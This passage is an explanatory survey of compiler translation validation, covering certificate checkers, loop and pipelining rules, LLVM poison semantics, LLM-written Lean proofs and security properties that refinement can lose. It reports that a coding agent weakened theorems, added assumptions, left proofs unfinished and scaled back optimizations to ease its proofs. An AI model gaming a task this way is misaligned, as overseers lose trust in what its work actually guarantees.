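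A checker also has to be fast. In *Formal verification of translation validators*, Tristan and Leroy (2008) proved the correctness of two validators for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor waits less. The validators run the original and the reordered instructions on symbols and compare the resulting expressions. According to *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* (Six, Gourdin and colleagues, 2022), this could take exponential time, so the validators never entered the main version of CompCert.

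If a program executes x = x + x thirty times, the full expression for x contains over a billion copies of the original symbol. Cyril Six and others solved this problem in 2020 by using hash-consing, which stores each distinct expression only once, in a form they proved correct.

The Axon compiler also has a proved checker, with about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof. Axon's optimizations total about 1,350 lines, half of which generate certificates. The proof is over three times as long as the optimizations, but once it was finished, Rinard could change them freely. The coding agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and implemented it within minutes, without changing any proof. Some programs then ran up to 1.85 times faster.

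If Axon's checker rejects an optimization, the compiler discards the change and continues with the program it had before. It can always fall back on the basic translation, because Rinard's agent also proved that this translation succeeds on every well-formed program. A validator used in place of that proof could not guarantee this, because it might reject a correct result.

### What users still have to trust

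The parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold are its trusted computing base. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides them into formal models, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. For CompCert, the lists given by Leroy and by Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, include:

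- the semantics of C and of the assembly language
- unproved parts of the front end, and unproved code that expands certain instructions into assembly
- the assembler, and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces and any libraries into one program
- Rocq, the tool that converts the compiler from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler.

The processor must also match the semantics given for its instructions. Validation replaces trust in the compiler with trust in the checker, but it still relies on all of these assumptions about languages and hardware. A proof about the checker also depends on the semantics and the proof assistant. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) add, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, that the way a proved compiler calls unproved routines can introduce errors too.

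Leroy was least worried about the proof assistant and considered the semantics the most delicate part. An error in Axon shows why. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, rounding only the final result. Axon's semantics describes this instruction as a multiplication and an addition that each round their result, so the answer it gives can differ slightly from the processor's. The proof does not reveal the error because the source language and the machine model both contain it. The source semantics is only about 200 lines long and the machine model about 500, so a careful review is feasible, but Rinard only scanned them.

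Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base by checking more of the chain. Berard and Kreckel describe a system that Framatome uses to produce software for nuclear power plants, including the software that shuts down a reactor. Control engineers draw diagrams of connected blocks, such as adders and switches. A generator turns each diagram into C, which CompCert compiles.

Between these two steps, a separate verifier reads the C and reconstructs the blocks and connections. It checks that they match the diagram exactly and that each block runs before the blocks that use its output. The diagram does not set an order for unconnected blocks, so the verifier accepts any order for them. The verifier must not share any code with the generator, because the same fault could then cause an error in the C and stop the verifier from detecting it. In an earlier nuclear project, engineers also used a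 tool called Valex to check the assembler and linker by comparing the finished machine code with CompCert's internal assembly program.

Berard and Kreckel found that one unproved part of CompCert produced slow code when it expanded instructions that copy blocks of memory. These instructions are very common in code generated from diagrams. In the modified compiler, an unproved routine merges neighbouring copies, a proved checker confirms the result, and a proved pass breaks the merged copies into pieces that the processor can handle. A much simpler unproved step remains. The functions that route input signals in software for a real safety system ran 1.64 times faster on average. The changes had not yet entered Framatome's production system.

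### The same optimizations built both ways

Compiler developers have generally chosen between proofs and checks by judgement. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) measured the difference by having a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, add three optimizations to a version of Axon that had none. For each optimization, the agent first built a version that produces certificates and then a version proved always correct.

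The first optimization removes unreachable code, which the program can never execute. The second extends the first to also remove dead assignments, whose values the program never reads. The third, constant propagation, replaces variables with constants where possible and does arithmetic before the program runs. Rinard supervised the agent with mostly short prompts and did not read its code.

| Optimization | Agent's time, with certificates | New lines of code | Agent's time, with proof | New lines of code | New lines of proof |
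|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 18 min | 42 | 5 h 58 min | 549 | 4,348 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 287 | 8 h 11 min | 734 | 8,158 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 149 | 9 h 40 min | 1,079 | 6,131 |

The proved versions took 19.9, 7.6 and 8.3 times as much of the agent's active time as the others. They also needed more supervision, as Rinard gave 117 prompts for them and 23 for the others.

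These ratios leave out work on the checker. While building the certified versions, the agent found that the checker rejected some correct certificates, for example when an instruction jumped to itself. Extending the checker took almost four hours, mostly because its proof had to change too. Including this work lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. Even these figures somewhat overstate the advantage of certificates, because the project began with a working, proved checker and Rinard did not count the work of building it. That work matters less as more optimizations share the checker.

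The agent repeatedly tried to make the proofs easier by making the optimizations do less. Its first proved version of unreachable code removal replaced the unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them, so no jump destination had to change. Then, instead of proving its search for reachable code correct, the agent added a check at run time and skipped the optimization if the check failed. For dead assignments, it initially handled only three of the nine kinds, and it treated an assignment as dead only if the program never read the variable anywhere. Rinard had to direct it to lift these restrictions one at a time.

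None of these shortcuts made the compiler incorrect. An optimization that does nothing satisfies the correctness theorem, so proving the theorem doesn't show that the agent built what its supervisor wanted. While building the original Axon compiler, the agent had also weakened the conclusions of theorems, added assumptions to them and left parts unproved. Those changes are more serious because they affect what is guaranteed, and someone has to read the theorem statements to notice them.

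The agent also chose slower algorithms because they were easier to reason about. One analysis repeatedly went through the entire program until nothing changed. A replacement that revisits only the affected instructions was between 35 and 393 times faster, but the agent then had to revise the proof.

The certified versions used faster algorithms from the start, and checking took up most of their running time. On the largest of 24 benchmark programs, certified constant propagation took 25 milliseconds to optimize the program, 4 to write the certificate and 401 to check it. The proved version needed no check but took 4,127 milliseconds. The proved version was usually faster on small programs, and each approach was faster on about half of the benchmarks overall.

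Checking takes up a smaller share of the computation when the optimization itself is hard. In the original Axon compiler, checking accounted for about 90% or more of the computation for simple optimizations but less than 2% for register allocation. This supports the common practice of proving simple passes correct and checking the output of complicated ones.

The experiment involved one supervisor, one agent and three fairly simple optimizations, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other projects. Rinard expects the gap to be larger for optimizations that are harder to prove. Later changes to a proved optimization also usually require changes to its proof, whereas changes to a certified one require no proof changes unless the checker has to handle something new.

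### Producers that nobody has to understand

The guarantee in a checked compilation does not depend on how the producer arrived at its output. CompCert's colouring routine could choose registers at random, and any program that passed the check would still be correct. Rinard could use optimizations whose code he had never read. The guarantee would hold even for a producer that nobody can understand, if there were a source to compare its output with, but a learned model has no such source.

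The check also has to cover the claim people want to make. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) presents a platform that answers questions about programs by translating the programs into logical formulas. Language models wrote its translators, and no human reviewed the code for semantic correctness. For a given program and input, the platform can run the source and the translation separately, convert the translation's states back into source states, and compare the two runs step by step. Kirsch notes that this is the wrong check for optimizing compilers, which do not preserve a program's structure closely enough.

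If the platform reports that some input makes a program fail, it can run the program on that input and observe the failure, so the answer is reliable even if every translator contains errors. If it reports that no input makes the program fail, no single run can confirm this, and the answer is only as reliable as the translations and the proof behind it. Most guarantees people want from a compiler or a neural network are of this second kind, claims that no input causes a failure.

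## Where aggressive optimization defeats the proof

A validator that fails to confirm a translation may have found a compiler bug. It may also have raised a false alarm because its method does not suit the optimization or it ran out of time. Occasionally there is no right answer yet, because people disagree about what the source program means. All these problems become more common as compilers optimize more aggressively.

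### Loops that run in a different order

Necula's validator for GCC matches points in the target with points in the source, including at least one in every loop. *VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) calls an optimization structure-preserving if such a matching exists, as it does for strength reduction and the removal of dead assignments. The paper calls an optimization structure-modifying if it rearranges a loop so thoroughly that no useful matching exists. Examples include loop interchange, which swaps an outer loop with an inner one, and tiling, which works through an array block by block.

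This source program, adapted from Goldberg, in *Translation Validation of Loop Optimizations and Software Pipelining in the TVOC Framework*, fills a two-by-two array:

```
for i1 = 1 to 2:
    for i2 = 1 to 2:
        A[i2, i1] = A[i2 - 1, i1] + Y[i2]
```

The first index of A is the row and the second is the column. Each element becomes the sum of the element above it and a number that belongs to its row. The source goes down one column and then the next. After loop interchange, the target goes along the rows:

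```
for j1 = 1 to 2:
    for j2 = 1 to 2:
        A[j1, j2] = A[j1 - 1, j2] + Y[j1]
```

On large arrays the target is usually faster, because C stores the elements of a row next to each other and processors read neighbouring elements quickly. The two programs write the elements in this order:

| Round | Source writes | Target writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A[1,1] | A[1,1] |
| 2 | A[2,1] | A[1,2] |
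| 3 | A[1,2] | A[2,1] |
| 4 | A[2,2] | A[2,2] |

After the second round, the two arrays differ. They agree again after the third, but only because the array is small. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the programs have filled the same elements only after the first round and after each of the last two. A simulation relation that requires equal arrays after every round therefore fails, although the translation is correct.

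Zuck and colleagues replace the simulation with a permutation rule. Let B(i) be the loop body in source iteration i, and let F be the function that maps each target iteration to the source iteration whose work it does. In the example, F(j1, j2) = (j2, j1). Write X ~ Y if the instruction sequences X and Y have the same effect. The source and target loops are equivalent if three conditions hold:

- Every source iteration is F(j) for some target iteration j.
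- Different target iterations have different values of F.
- If the source runs i before i′ but the target does the work of i′ before that of i, then B(i); B(i′) ~ B(i′); B(i).

The first two conditions ensure that the target does all of the source's work exactly once. The last ensures that the changes in order do not matter. In the example, the four iterations form six pairs, and only one pair changes order. The source runs (1, 2) before (2, 1), and the target does the opposite. Their bodies are:

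```
B(1,2):  A[2,1] = A[1,1] + Y[2]
B(2,1):  A[1,2] = A[0,2] + Y[1]
```

Neither assignment changes anything that the other reads or writes, so they have the same effect in either order and the interchange is correct. The argument also works for arrays of any size, because the interchange reorders two iterations only if they belong to different columns, and each iteration touches only its own column. A theorem prover can establish this from a few inequalities between integers.

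Now suppose the body is `A[i2, i1] = A[i2 - 1, i1 + 1] + Y[i2]`, which reads from the next column. Then B(1,2) reads A[1,2], and B(2,1) writes it. If the array starts with zeros and Y contains 10 and 20, the source stores 20 in A[2,1] and the target stores 30. The last condition of the rule correctly fails, because the interchange is a wrong translation.

The rule can also reject a correct reordering. Suppose each round leaves a temporary value in a variable t that the program never reads after the loop. Swapping two rounds can change the final value of t. This doesn't affect the program's result, but the rule still fails unless the validator has information that t can be ignored.

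The validator needs F to apply the rule. Goldberg describes how Intel's Open Research Compiler wrote a file listing its loop optimizations, which the validator TVOC used to construct the conditions. Without such a file, TVOC has to guess which optimizations were applied. Either way, it checks that the target results from those optimizations, so it does not have to rely on the file being correct.

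Some loop optimizations still allow a simulation. Loop unrolling, for example, copies the loop body so that each target round does the work of several source rounds. Zuck and colleagues handle a loop unrolled three times by matching one target round with three source rounds. In an earlier project, validation of the same example failed for another compiler, Trimaran, which had generated code that could crash with an illegal memory access when the source would not. However, VOC did not check for errors such as overflow or out-of-bounds array accesses, so it could reject correct translations and accept wrong ones.

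### Rounds that overlap

Software pipelining starts one round of a loop before the previous one has finished. Take a loop that repeats this body N times:

```
B:  x = a[i]
    b[i] = x + 5
    i = i + 1
```

Reading from memory is slow, so the processor may have to wait for x before it can do the addition. A pipelined version reads the next element early. It consists of an opening P, a kernel S that runs N − 1 times, and an ending E:

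```
P:  x = a[i]

S:  b[i] = x + 5
    i = i + 1
    x = a[i]

E:  b[i] = x + 5
    i = i + 1
```

At the end of each kernel round, the target has already read an element that the source has yet to reach. In realistic cases, the kernel mixes instructions from several source rounds, which makes a simulation relation complicated. Goldberg describes a simpler rule by Tristan and Leroy. If P and E together do the work of μ source rounds, and each run of S does the work of δ rounds, then

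(Bᵘ ~ P; E) and (E; Bᵈ ~ S; E) ⟹ Bᴺ ~ P; Sᵐ; E

where u = μ, d = δ and m = (N − μ)/δ. The number of rounds N must be at least μ, and N − μ must be a multiple of δ. The compiler adds code that handles other values of N separately.

In the example, μ = δ = 1. P followed by E is the original body, and E; B and S; E are the same five instructions. For N = 3, applying the conditions repeatedly gives

B; B; B ~ P; E; B; B ~ P; S; E; B ~ P; S; S; E

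The same induction works for every N. P, S and E contain no loops, so a solver only has to compare short instruction sequences, even though N is unknown until the program runs. The conditions can fail for a correct pipeline, but according to Tristan and Leroy this does not happen in practice.

### Poison and undef

In LLVM's intermediate representation, LLVM IR, some operations, such as division by zero, immediately cause undefined behaviour. Others, such as an addition marked as never overflowing, return a special value called poison if they do overflow. Arithmetic on poison gives poison, and the program has undefined behaviour only if it uses the value in certain ways, such as deciding which branch to take. This lets the compiler move an addition out of a loop, for example, and compute it even though the program may never need the result. If the addition overflows but nothing uses the result,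 the program's behaviour is still defined.

LLVM has another special value, undef, mostly for reads of memory that the program has not initialized. It stands for any value of its type and can be a different one at each use. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that `x + x` is therefore not equivalent to `2 * x`. If x is undef, its two uses in `x + x` could be 3 and 4, giving 7, whereas `2 * x` is always even. Replacing `x + x` with `2 * x` is a refinement, but the reverse is not. The `freeze` instruction solves this by choosing one arbitrary value and keeping it.

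Undef has made LLVM's semantics so hard to reason about that the project has deprecated it. Without undef, the refinement rule has three cases, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state for every input:

- If the source has immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return anything, including poison, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
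- If the source returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value without immediate undefined behaviour.

A bug in LLVM shows why the difference between poison and immediate undefined behaviour matters. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles et al., 2025) describes a source that reads 16 bytes starting at address p, replaces the byte at position idx, and writes all 16 bytes back. LLVM shortened this to one instruction that writes the new byte at address p + idx. For positions 0 to 15 this is correct. If idx is 20, the source fills its 16 bytes with poison and leaves the rest of memory alone, but the target overwrites a byte that belongs to something else. An attacker who controls idx might be able to exploit this. The corrected target first reduces idx modulo 16, so an idx of 20 changes byte 4, which is allowed because the source makes that byte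 poison.

Sometimes the language's definition does not settle whether an optimization is correct. One example is replacing `c ? true : y` with `c or y`. If c is true and y is poison, `c or y` is poison. The replacement is therefore wrong if `c ? true : y` ignores the value it does not choose, but correct if poison in either alternative makes the whole expression poison. LLVM's documentation was vague about this instruction. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which caused wrong code in real programs.

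Each optimization could be correct under its own interpretation, so a proof about one of them would not have resolved the conflict. The Alive2 team explained the options to LLVM's developers, who had to agree on one. The team also helped fix the definition and the code, and by 2021 it had contributed eight changes to the language reference.

### Bounds and timeouts

Refinement is undecidable even when everybody agrees on the semantics, so Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores any execution that needs more iterations. If the target is wrong only from the hundredth iteration onwards and Alive2 checks 64, it will accept the translation. The number of copies needed also depends on the optimization. If each target iteration does the work of 32 source iterations, Alive2 must copy the source's body at least 64 times to cover two target iterations.

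Another restriction is that Alive2 checks integers of one fixed size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers does not cover 64-bit ones. Large numbers are also expensive. The SMT solver converts arithmetic into circuits of simple logical operations on single bits, which hides the algebra. Liao and colleagues give this rewrite for unsigned integers as an example:

```
(x / y) * y <= x    becomes    true
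```

The optimization is correct, because dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again can never give more than x, and division by zero is undefined in the source. Alive2 still failed to confirm the 32-bit version within two hours.

Alive2's developers were willing to miss bugs to avoid false alarms. When a program calls a function that Alive2 does not model, Alive2 assumes the function could do anything. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting a bug. This made its reports useful to LLVM developers. By 2021 the number of bugs the team had found with LLVM's own tests had risen from 27 to 47, and developers had fixed 28 of them.

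Those bugs were in the optimizations that LLVM performs on its intermediate representation (IR). Berger and colleagues built arm-tv to check the next stage, the backend, which turns LLVM IR into machine code, in this case for 64-bit ARM processors. The tool translates the machine code back into LLVM IR and uses an extended version of Alive2 to check that the result refines the original. Between April 2022 and July 2025, the team found 45 bugs that produced wrong code, and LLVM's developers fixed 39 of them. The other six all involved undefined behaviour.

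arm-tv gave up on a function after ten minutes. This happened for 3.1% of 232,981 functions from LLVM's tests, but for 40% of 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a collection of realistic programs. The SPEC functions are larger and use pointers more heavily. The team found no wrong code in SPEC, and most of its bugs came from randomly generated or altered programs. But this tells us little about the functions that timed out. Many functions in both collections also used features that arm-tv did not support.

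The team also encountered false alarms. To save time, arm-tv assumes that each memory access in the machine code has the same alignment as the corresponding access in the source. If the backend reorders the reads, arm-tv can pair the wrong ones and report an error that does not exist. Rerunning the check without this assumption shows whether the error is real.

In another case, arm-tv reported a real disagreement but treated the wrong behaviour as correct. ARM's rules for function calls and an annotation in LLVM IR differed on how to extend a one-bit argument to a full register, and LLVM's two code generators for ARM each implemented a different interpretation. arm-tv used the same interpretation as one generator and reported an error in the other. LLVM's developers then decided that the generator reported as faulty was correct, so the other generator and arm-tv both had to change.

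### Floating-point sums and shared memory

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the grouping of a sum can affect the answer. With ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers,

(10²⁰ + (−10²⁰)) + 1 = 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

because the 1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number. Changing the grouping is called reassociation. Compilers want to do it because they can then add several parts of a long sum in parallel. For the same reason, the permutation rule allows a compiler to reverse a loop that adds up integers but not one that adds up floating-point numbers.

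Reassociation is an incorrect translation if the source specifies one order of rounding. Programmers can permit it, for example with `-ffast-math` in GCC and Clang. One way to validate the target would then be to count every result of a permitted grouping as a valid result of the source. The target refines the source if its result is among them. This soon takes a lot of computation, since even a sum of ten numbers in a fixed order has 4,862 groupings. It also doesn't show whether the result is accurate. Berger and colleagues avoided the problem by compiling the SPEC programs with an option that forbids such rewrites.

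In 2021, LLVM's developers had not agreed on the semantics of NaN, the floating-point value that represents an invalid result. NaN has many possible bit patterns, and processors use different ones. If a program reinterprets a NaN's bits as an integer, LLVM could define the result as those exact bits or as an arbitrary NaN pattern. Alive2 used the second definition, but Lopes and colleagues found that either one makes some of LLVM's existing optimizations incorrect.

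Programs with several threads present a different difficulty, because one thread can observe another's intermediate states. Suppose `data` and `ready` both start at 0:

```
Thread 1:  data = 5
           ready = 1

Thread 2:  if ready == 1: print data
```

A validator that checks only thread 1 would let the compiler swap the two assignments, because the final values are the same. But thread 2 could then run between them and print 0. In C, the swap is correct if these are ordinary variables, because unsynchronized access from two threads is undefined behaviour. If the programmer used synchronized operations to ensure `data` is ready first, the swap is a bug.

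Berger and colleagues do not plan to make arm-tv reason about several threads at once. They suggest checking local rules instead, such as reporting an error if the backend illegally moves a memory access past a synchronization instruction. These checks would catch some wrong translations without considering every way the threads could interleave, but they would not prove that the whole program is correct.

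### Compiler records and e-graphs

The validator does not have to guess what the compiler did if the compiler records it, as Intel's does in a file. In a June 2026 keynote, *Compiler-assisted Translation Validation*, Zhang proposed using the records that LLVM produces during a translation to make validation faster and applicable to more optimizations. Crellvm, an earlier system, went further and made LLVM supply certificates for a verified checker. Both approaches require compiler developers to update the extra output when they change the optimizations.

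Another possibility is to search many rewrites at once. An e-graph is a data structure that groups expressions into classes of equal ones. Suppose the source computes `(x + y) * 2` and the target computes `(y << 1) + (x << 1)`, where `<< 1` shifts the bits one place to the left and so doubles the number. A validator can put both expressions into an e-graph and apply three rules wherever they fit:

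1. Multiplying out the bracket puts `x * 2 + y * 2` in the source's class.
2. Replacing multiplication by 2 with a shift puts `x * 2` and `x << 1` in one class, and `y * 2` and `y << 1` in another.
3. Swapping the two sides of the sum puts the target in the source's class, which proves that they are equal.

A single sum in the e-graph that refers to the classes of `x * 2` and `y * 2` represents four expressions, so the e-graph does not need to store each one separately. Equality saturation means applying the rules until they add nothing new or the validator reaches a limit. Because the e-graph keeps the old expressions, the order of the rules does not matter. Liao and colleagues note that several tools use equality saturation or similar graphs to check compiler transformations, and researchers have also applied e-graphs to neural network computations.

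A validator based on e-graphs can only find equalities that follow from its rules. It raises a false alarm if a necessary rule is missing, and it may accept a wrong translation if a rule is wrong. Undefined behaviour is also hard to handle, because refinement, unlike equality, works in only one direction. A compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with "true" for signed integers, but an e-graph that treated them as equal would also allow "true" to be replaced with `x + 1 > x`, which can introduce undefined behaviour.

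### Proofs written by language models

Proof assistants can handle loops with any number of iterations and integers of any size, but writing the proofs used to take people a lot of time. Liao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to write them. Their system, Trivet, first generates a Lean theorem and an outline of its proof from the source and target. The outline splits the problem according to which operations could return poison or have undefined behaviour. Trivet proves the routine cases automatically and leaves the remaining proofs to the model, such as the proof that the two results are equal when the source is well defined.

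The model searches for a counterexample while it tries to prove the theorem. Lean checks either answer, and Trivet rejects a proof if the model has changed the theorem, left gaps or added its own axioms.

The team tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real ones from LLVM, half correct and half wrong:

| Transformations | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no loop, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 | 20 |
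| Correct, no loop, any integer size | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Wrong, no loop, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Wrong, no loop, any integer size | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 | 14 | not compared |
| Wrong, with a loop | 14 | 13 | not compared |

Trivet settled 147 of them. That count overstates Trivet's advantage over Alive2 in everyday use, because the team chose half of the fixed-size cases without loops to be hard for Alive2. On the 15 easier cases where the transformation was correct, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. Without the proof outline, the model produced 26 fewer proofs and counterexamples. For correct transformations without loops that it could prove with or without the outline, removing the outline raised the average cost from $1.47 to $13.23.

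In one of the loop transformations, the source divides n by a to get x, then counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The target simply divides n by a · b. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source gets x = 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and the target divides 100 by 12 and also gets 8. The model had to find an invariant, with q as the number of subtractions so far:

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a · b)⌋

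Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each round adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x/b⌋, so their sum stays the same. When no more subtractions are possible, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q equals the target's answer.

The transformation that Trivet failed to settle takes a loop that starts at 0 and adds x n times, and replaces it with `x * n`. The two are equal for ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is poison, the source never uses x and returns 0, while the target returns poison. The translation is therefore wrong, but Trivet failed to find this counterexample in five attempts. It did refute the version for integers of any size.

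Trivet handles loops only when the source has a single simple loop and the target has none. It also cannot yet handle memory operations or floating-point numbers. Because of these limits, it cannot yet handle loop interchange on an array or software pipelining.

Other researchers have used similar methods to check translations from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent many of the memory errors common in C. Language models can produce these translations. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) compiles both programs to LLVM IR and has AI agents prove in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version. The translations can restructure a program much more freely than a compiler pass can. In one example, both programs sort a list of n numbers and look for equal neighbours. After compilation, the C version counts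 a position i up from 1, while the Rust version counts the remaining numbers k down from n. A proof can match the two loops by using i + k = n + 1.

The two languages also store lists differently. C uses a pointer to the first element, whereas Rust's usual type also stores the length and the amount of reserved space. The proof therefore relates both representations to the same abstract list instead of comparing memory directly.

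Kim and colleagues tested their system on Rust translations of 519 C programs. It proved 486 correct, found three wrong and left 30 unsettled. Validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The proofs cover all executions of the compiled programs, but they do not show that the C and Rust compilers produced correct LLVM IR. They also exclude undef, which the system must first remove from the compiled code.

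*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* applies the idea to smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large amounts of money. Their low-level code, called bytecode, cannot be changed after deployment, so a proof about it remains valid. The proof compares the bytecode with a readable specification rather than with the compiler's input. An AI agent completes this specification from an automatically generated draft and tests it against the bytecode. Agents proved that 35 real contracts refine their specifications. For the nine contracts with detailed records, each proof took six to 35 hours to write, and four needed no human input after the initial prompt. Repairing a proof after a change to one contract took less than two hours, compared with 18 for the original.

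An incorrect specification may make the proof impossible, but it cannot make Lean accept a false statement about the bytecode. People still have to read the specification to find out what the contract does. The refinement relation does not compare gas use or the events that contracts can record for other software to read. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, so a contract can satisfy its specification and still cost far more to run than its users expect.

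## Properties that a correct translation can lose

A compiler can translate a program correctly and still weaken its security. Some security properties depend on things that the refinement relation ignores, such as the smart contracts' use of gas. Others can fail even when the relation covers everything they depend on. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve a property of the source program if the property depends only on observable behaviour and removing behaviours cannot violate it.

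### One execution or many

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of its possible executions, each of which is a trace, or sequence of states. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces. A system with the set of traces T has the property if

T ⊆ P

A trace property can be checked on each execution separately. For example, "the system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an execution that does this violates it regardless of what happens in other executions.

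Some requirements cannot be checked by looking at each execution separately. If a service must respond within one second on average over all its executions, whether a three-second response is acceptable depends on the other response times. The same is true of secrecy. To tell whether a program that prints 7 has leaked a password, one has to know what it would have printed with a different password.

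Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of executions a hyperproperty. It is a set H of permitted sets of traces, and the system has the hyperproperty if

T ∈ H

A well-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe.

### What the semantics leaves out

This function, adapted from D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, erases a secret key after using it:

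```c
void crypt() {
    int key = read_key();
    use(key);
    key = 0;
}
```

The program never reads `key` after the last assignment, so an optimizing compiler may delete that assignment as dead. GCC does this by default when optimization is on. The target produces the same outputs as the source, and researchers have formally proved this optimization correct. But without that assignment, the key stays in memory after the function returns, and an attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in the program may be able to read it.

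D'Silva and colleagues call this discrepancy the correctness-security gap. It arises because the proofs model the program's state but not the machine's. In C's semantics, local variables stop existing when their function returns, so no later step can read them. On a real machine, returning usually moves a pointer and leaves the old values in memory. Inlining, which copies a function's body into the function that calls it, can also expose a secret by keeping it in memory for as long as the caller runs.

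The semantics also leaves out time. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, discuss a function that returns x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious way to write it is with an `if`, but an attacker may be able to find out which branch the processor took, from the running time or from changes in a shared cache. Cryptographers therefore write something like this:

```c
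mask = create_bitmask(bit);
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. If the bit is 1, combining x with the mask leaves x unchanged and combining y with the opposite mask gives 0, so the result is x. If the bit is 0, the result is y. The program executes the same instructions in both cases. People call this style constant-time programming, although it forbids secret-dependent branches and memory addresses rather than fixing the running time.

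One of LLVM's passes recognizes the pattern and replaces it with a `select` instruction, which chooses between two values. On 64-bit x86 processors, the backend sometimes implements `select` with an instruction that needs no branch, but on RISC-V and MIPS processors it can produce the branch that the programmer avoided. The translation is correct because the result is still the same value, x or y.

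Memory accesses can reveal secrets too. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Laporte, 2018) gives an example in which the source uses arithmetic to move a letter 13 places along the alphabet, while the target looks up the answer in a table of 26 letters. Both return the same letter, but the target reads an address that depends on the secret input.

Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens by compiling eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six kinds of processor. They ran the algorithms with different keys and compared the instructions executed and the addresses accessed. In 429 of the 5,716 compiled programs, the compiler had introduced at least one branch or jump that depended on the key, and in 368 it had introduced at least one memory access that did. Some of these leaks were in HACL*, whose source code had been formally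 proved free of them.

An attacker might not be able to exploit every case, but the team ran each algorithm only eight times, so it may have missed some. Careful programming does not reliably prevent the problem. One widely used piece of code with a bitmask compiled without the problem on every compiler in the study, but small changes, such as moving part of the calculation into its own function, brought the problem back. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) proposes hiding the connection between the mask and the secret bit so that the compiler cannot recognize the pattern.

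Xu, Lu and colleagues note in *Silent Bugs Matter* that people disagree about whether such cases are compiler bugs. Compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language definition, and C's definition guarantees nothing about running time or data left in memory.

### What removing behaviours can break

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a loss that has nothing to do with missing observables. In a simple version of their example, a program holds a secret bit h and outputs a random bit o. Suppose the semantics treats the random bit as an open choice, so the source may output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Its possible pairs (h, o) are

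{(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}

A compiler may settle an open choice as it likes. If the target always outputs h, its pairs are

{(0, 0), (1, 1)}

Both of the target's pairs of secret and output are also possible in the source, so the target refines the source. But the source has the same possible outputs for either secret, whereas the target outputs the secret itself.

A correct translation of LLVM's `freeze`, which replaces an undefined value with an arbitrary one, could leak a secret, because the most efficient choice is often whatever a register already contains. A programmer who needs a random bit should instead obtain it from outside the program, for example with a system call. The semantics then treats the bit as an input, so the compiler can't choose its value.

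Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that are safe from this problem. A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if

T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T ⟹ T′ ∈ H

Refinement makes the target's behaviours a subset of the source's, so if the source satisfies a subset-closed hyperproperty, the target does too. Every trace property P is subset-closed, because T′ ⊆ T and T ⊆ P imply T′ ⊆ P.

Many forms of secrecy also pass it. One example is the requirement that any two executions with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. Only a pair of executions can violate this requirement, and removing executions cannot create a new pair. The requirement in the random-bit example is different because it holds only if certain executions exist. If the program can output 0 when the secret is 0, it must also be able to output 0 when the secret is 1, so removing the second execution breaks the requirement.

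*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) states that a correct compiler preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties, including noninterference for the inputs and outputs that appear in the trace. If the source has exactly one behaviour for each input, the compiler preserves every property of observable behaviour, whether or not it is subset-closed, because the target must have some behaviour for each input and the source's is the only one allowed.

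### Making leaks observable

If a property depends on something the semantics omits, one remedy is to add the missing information to the semantics. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) did this for CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. They extended its traces with leakage events, which record the outcome of every condition and the address of every memory access and called function. A program is constant-time if any two executions that differ only in their secret inputs have the same leakage.

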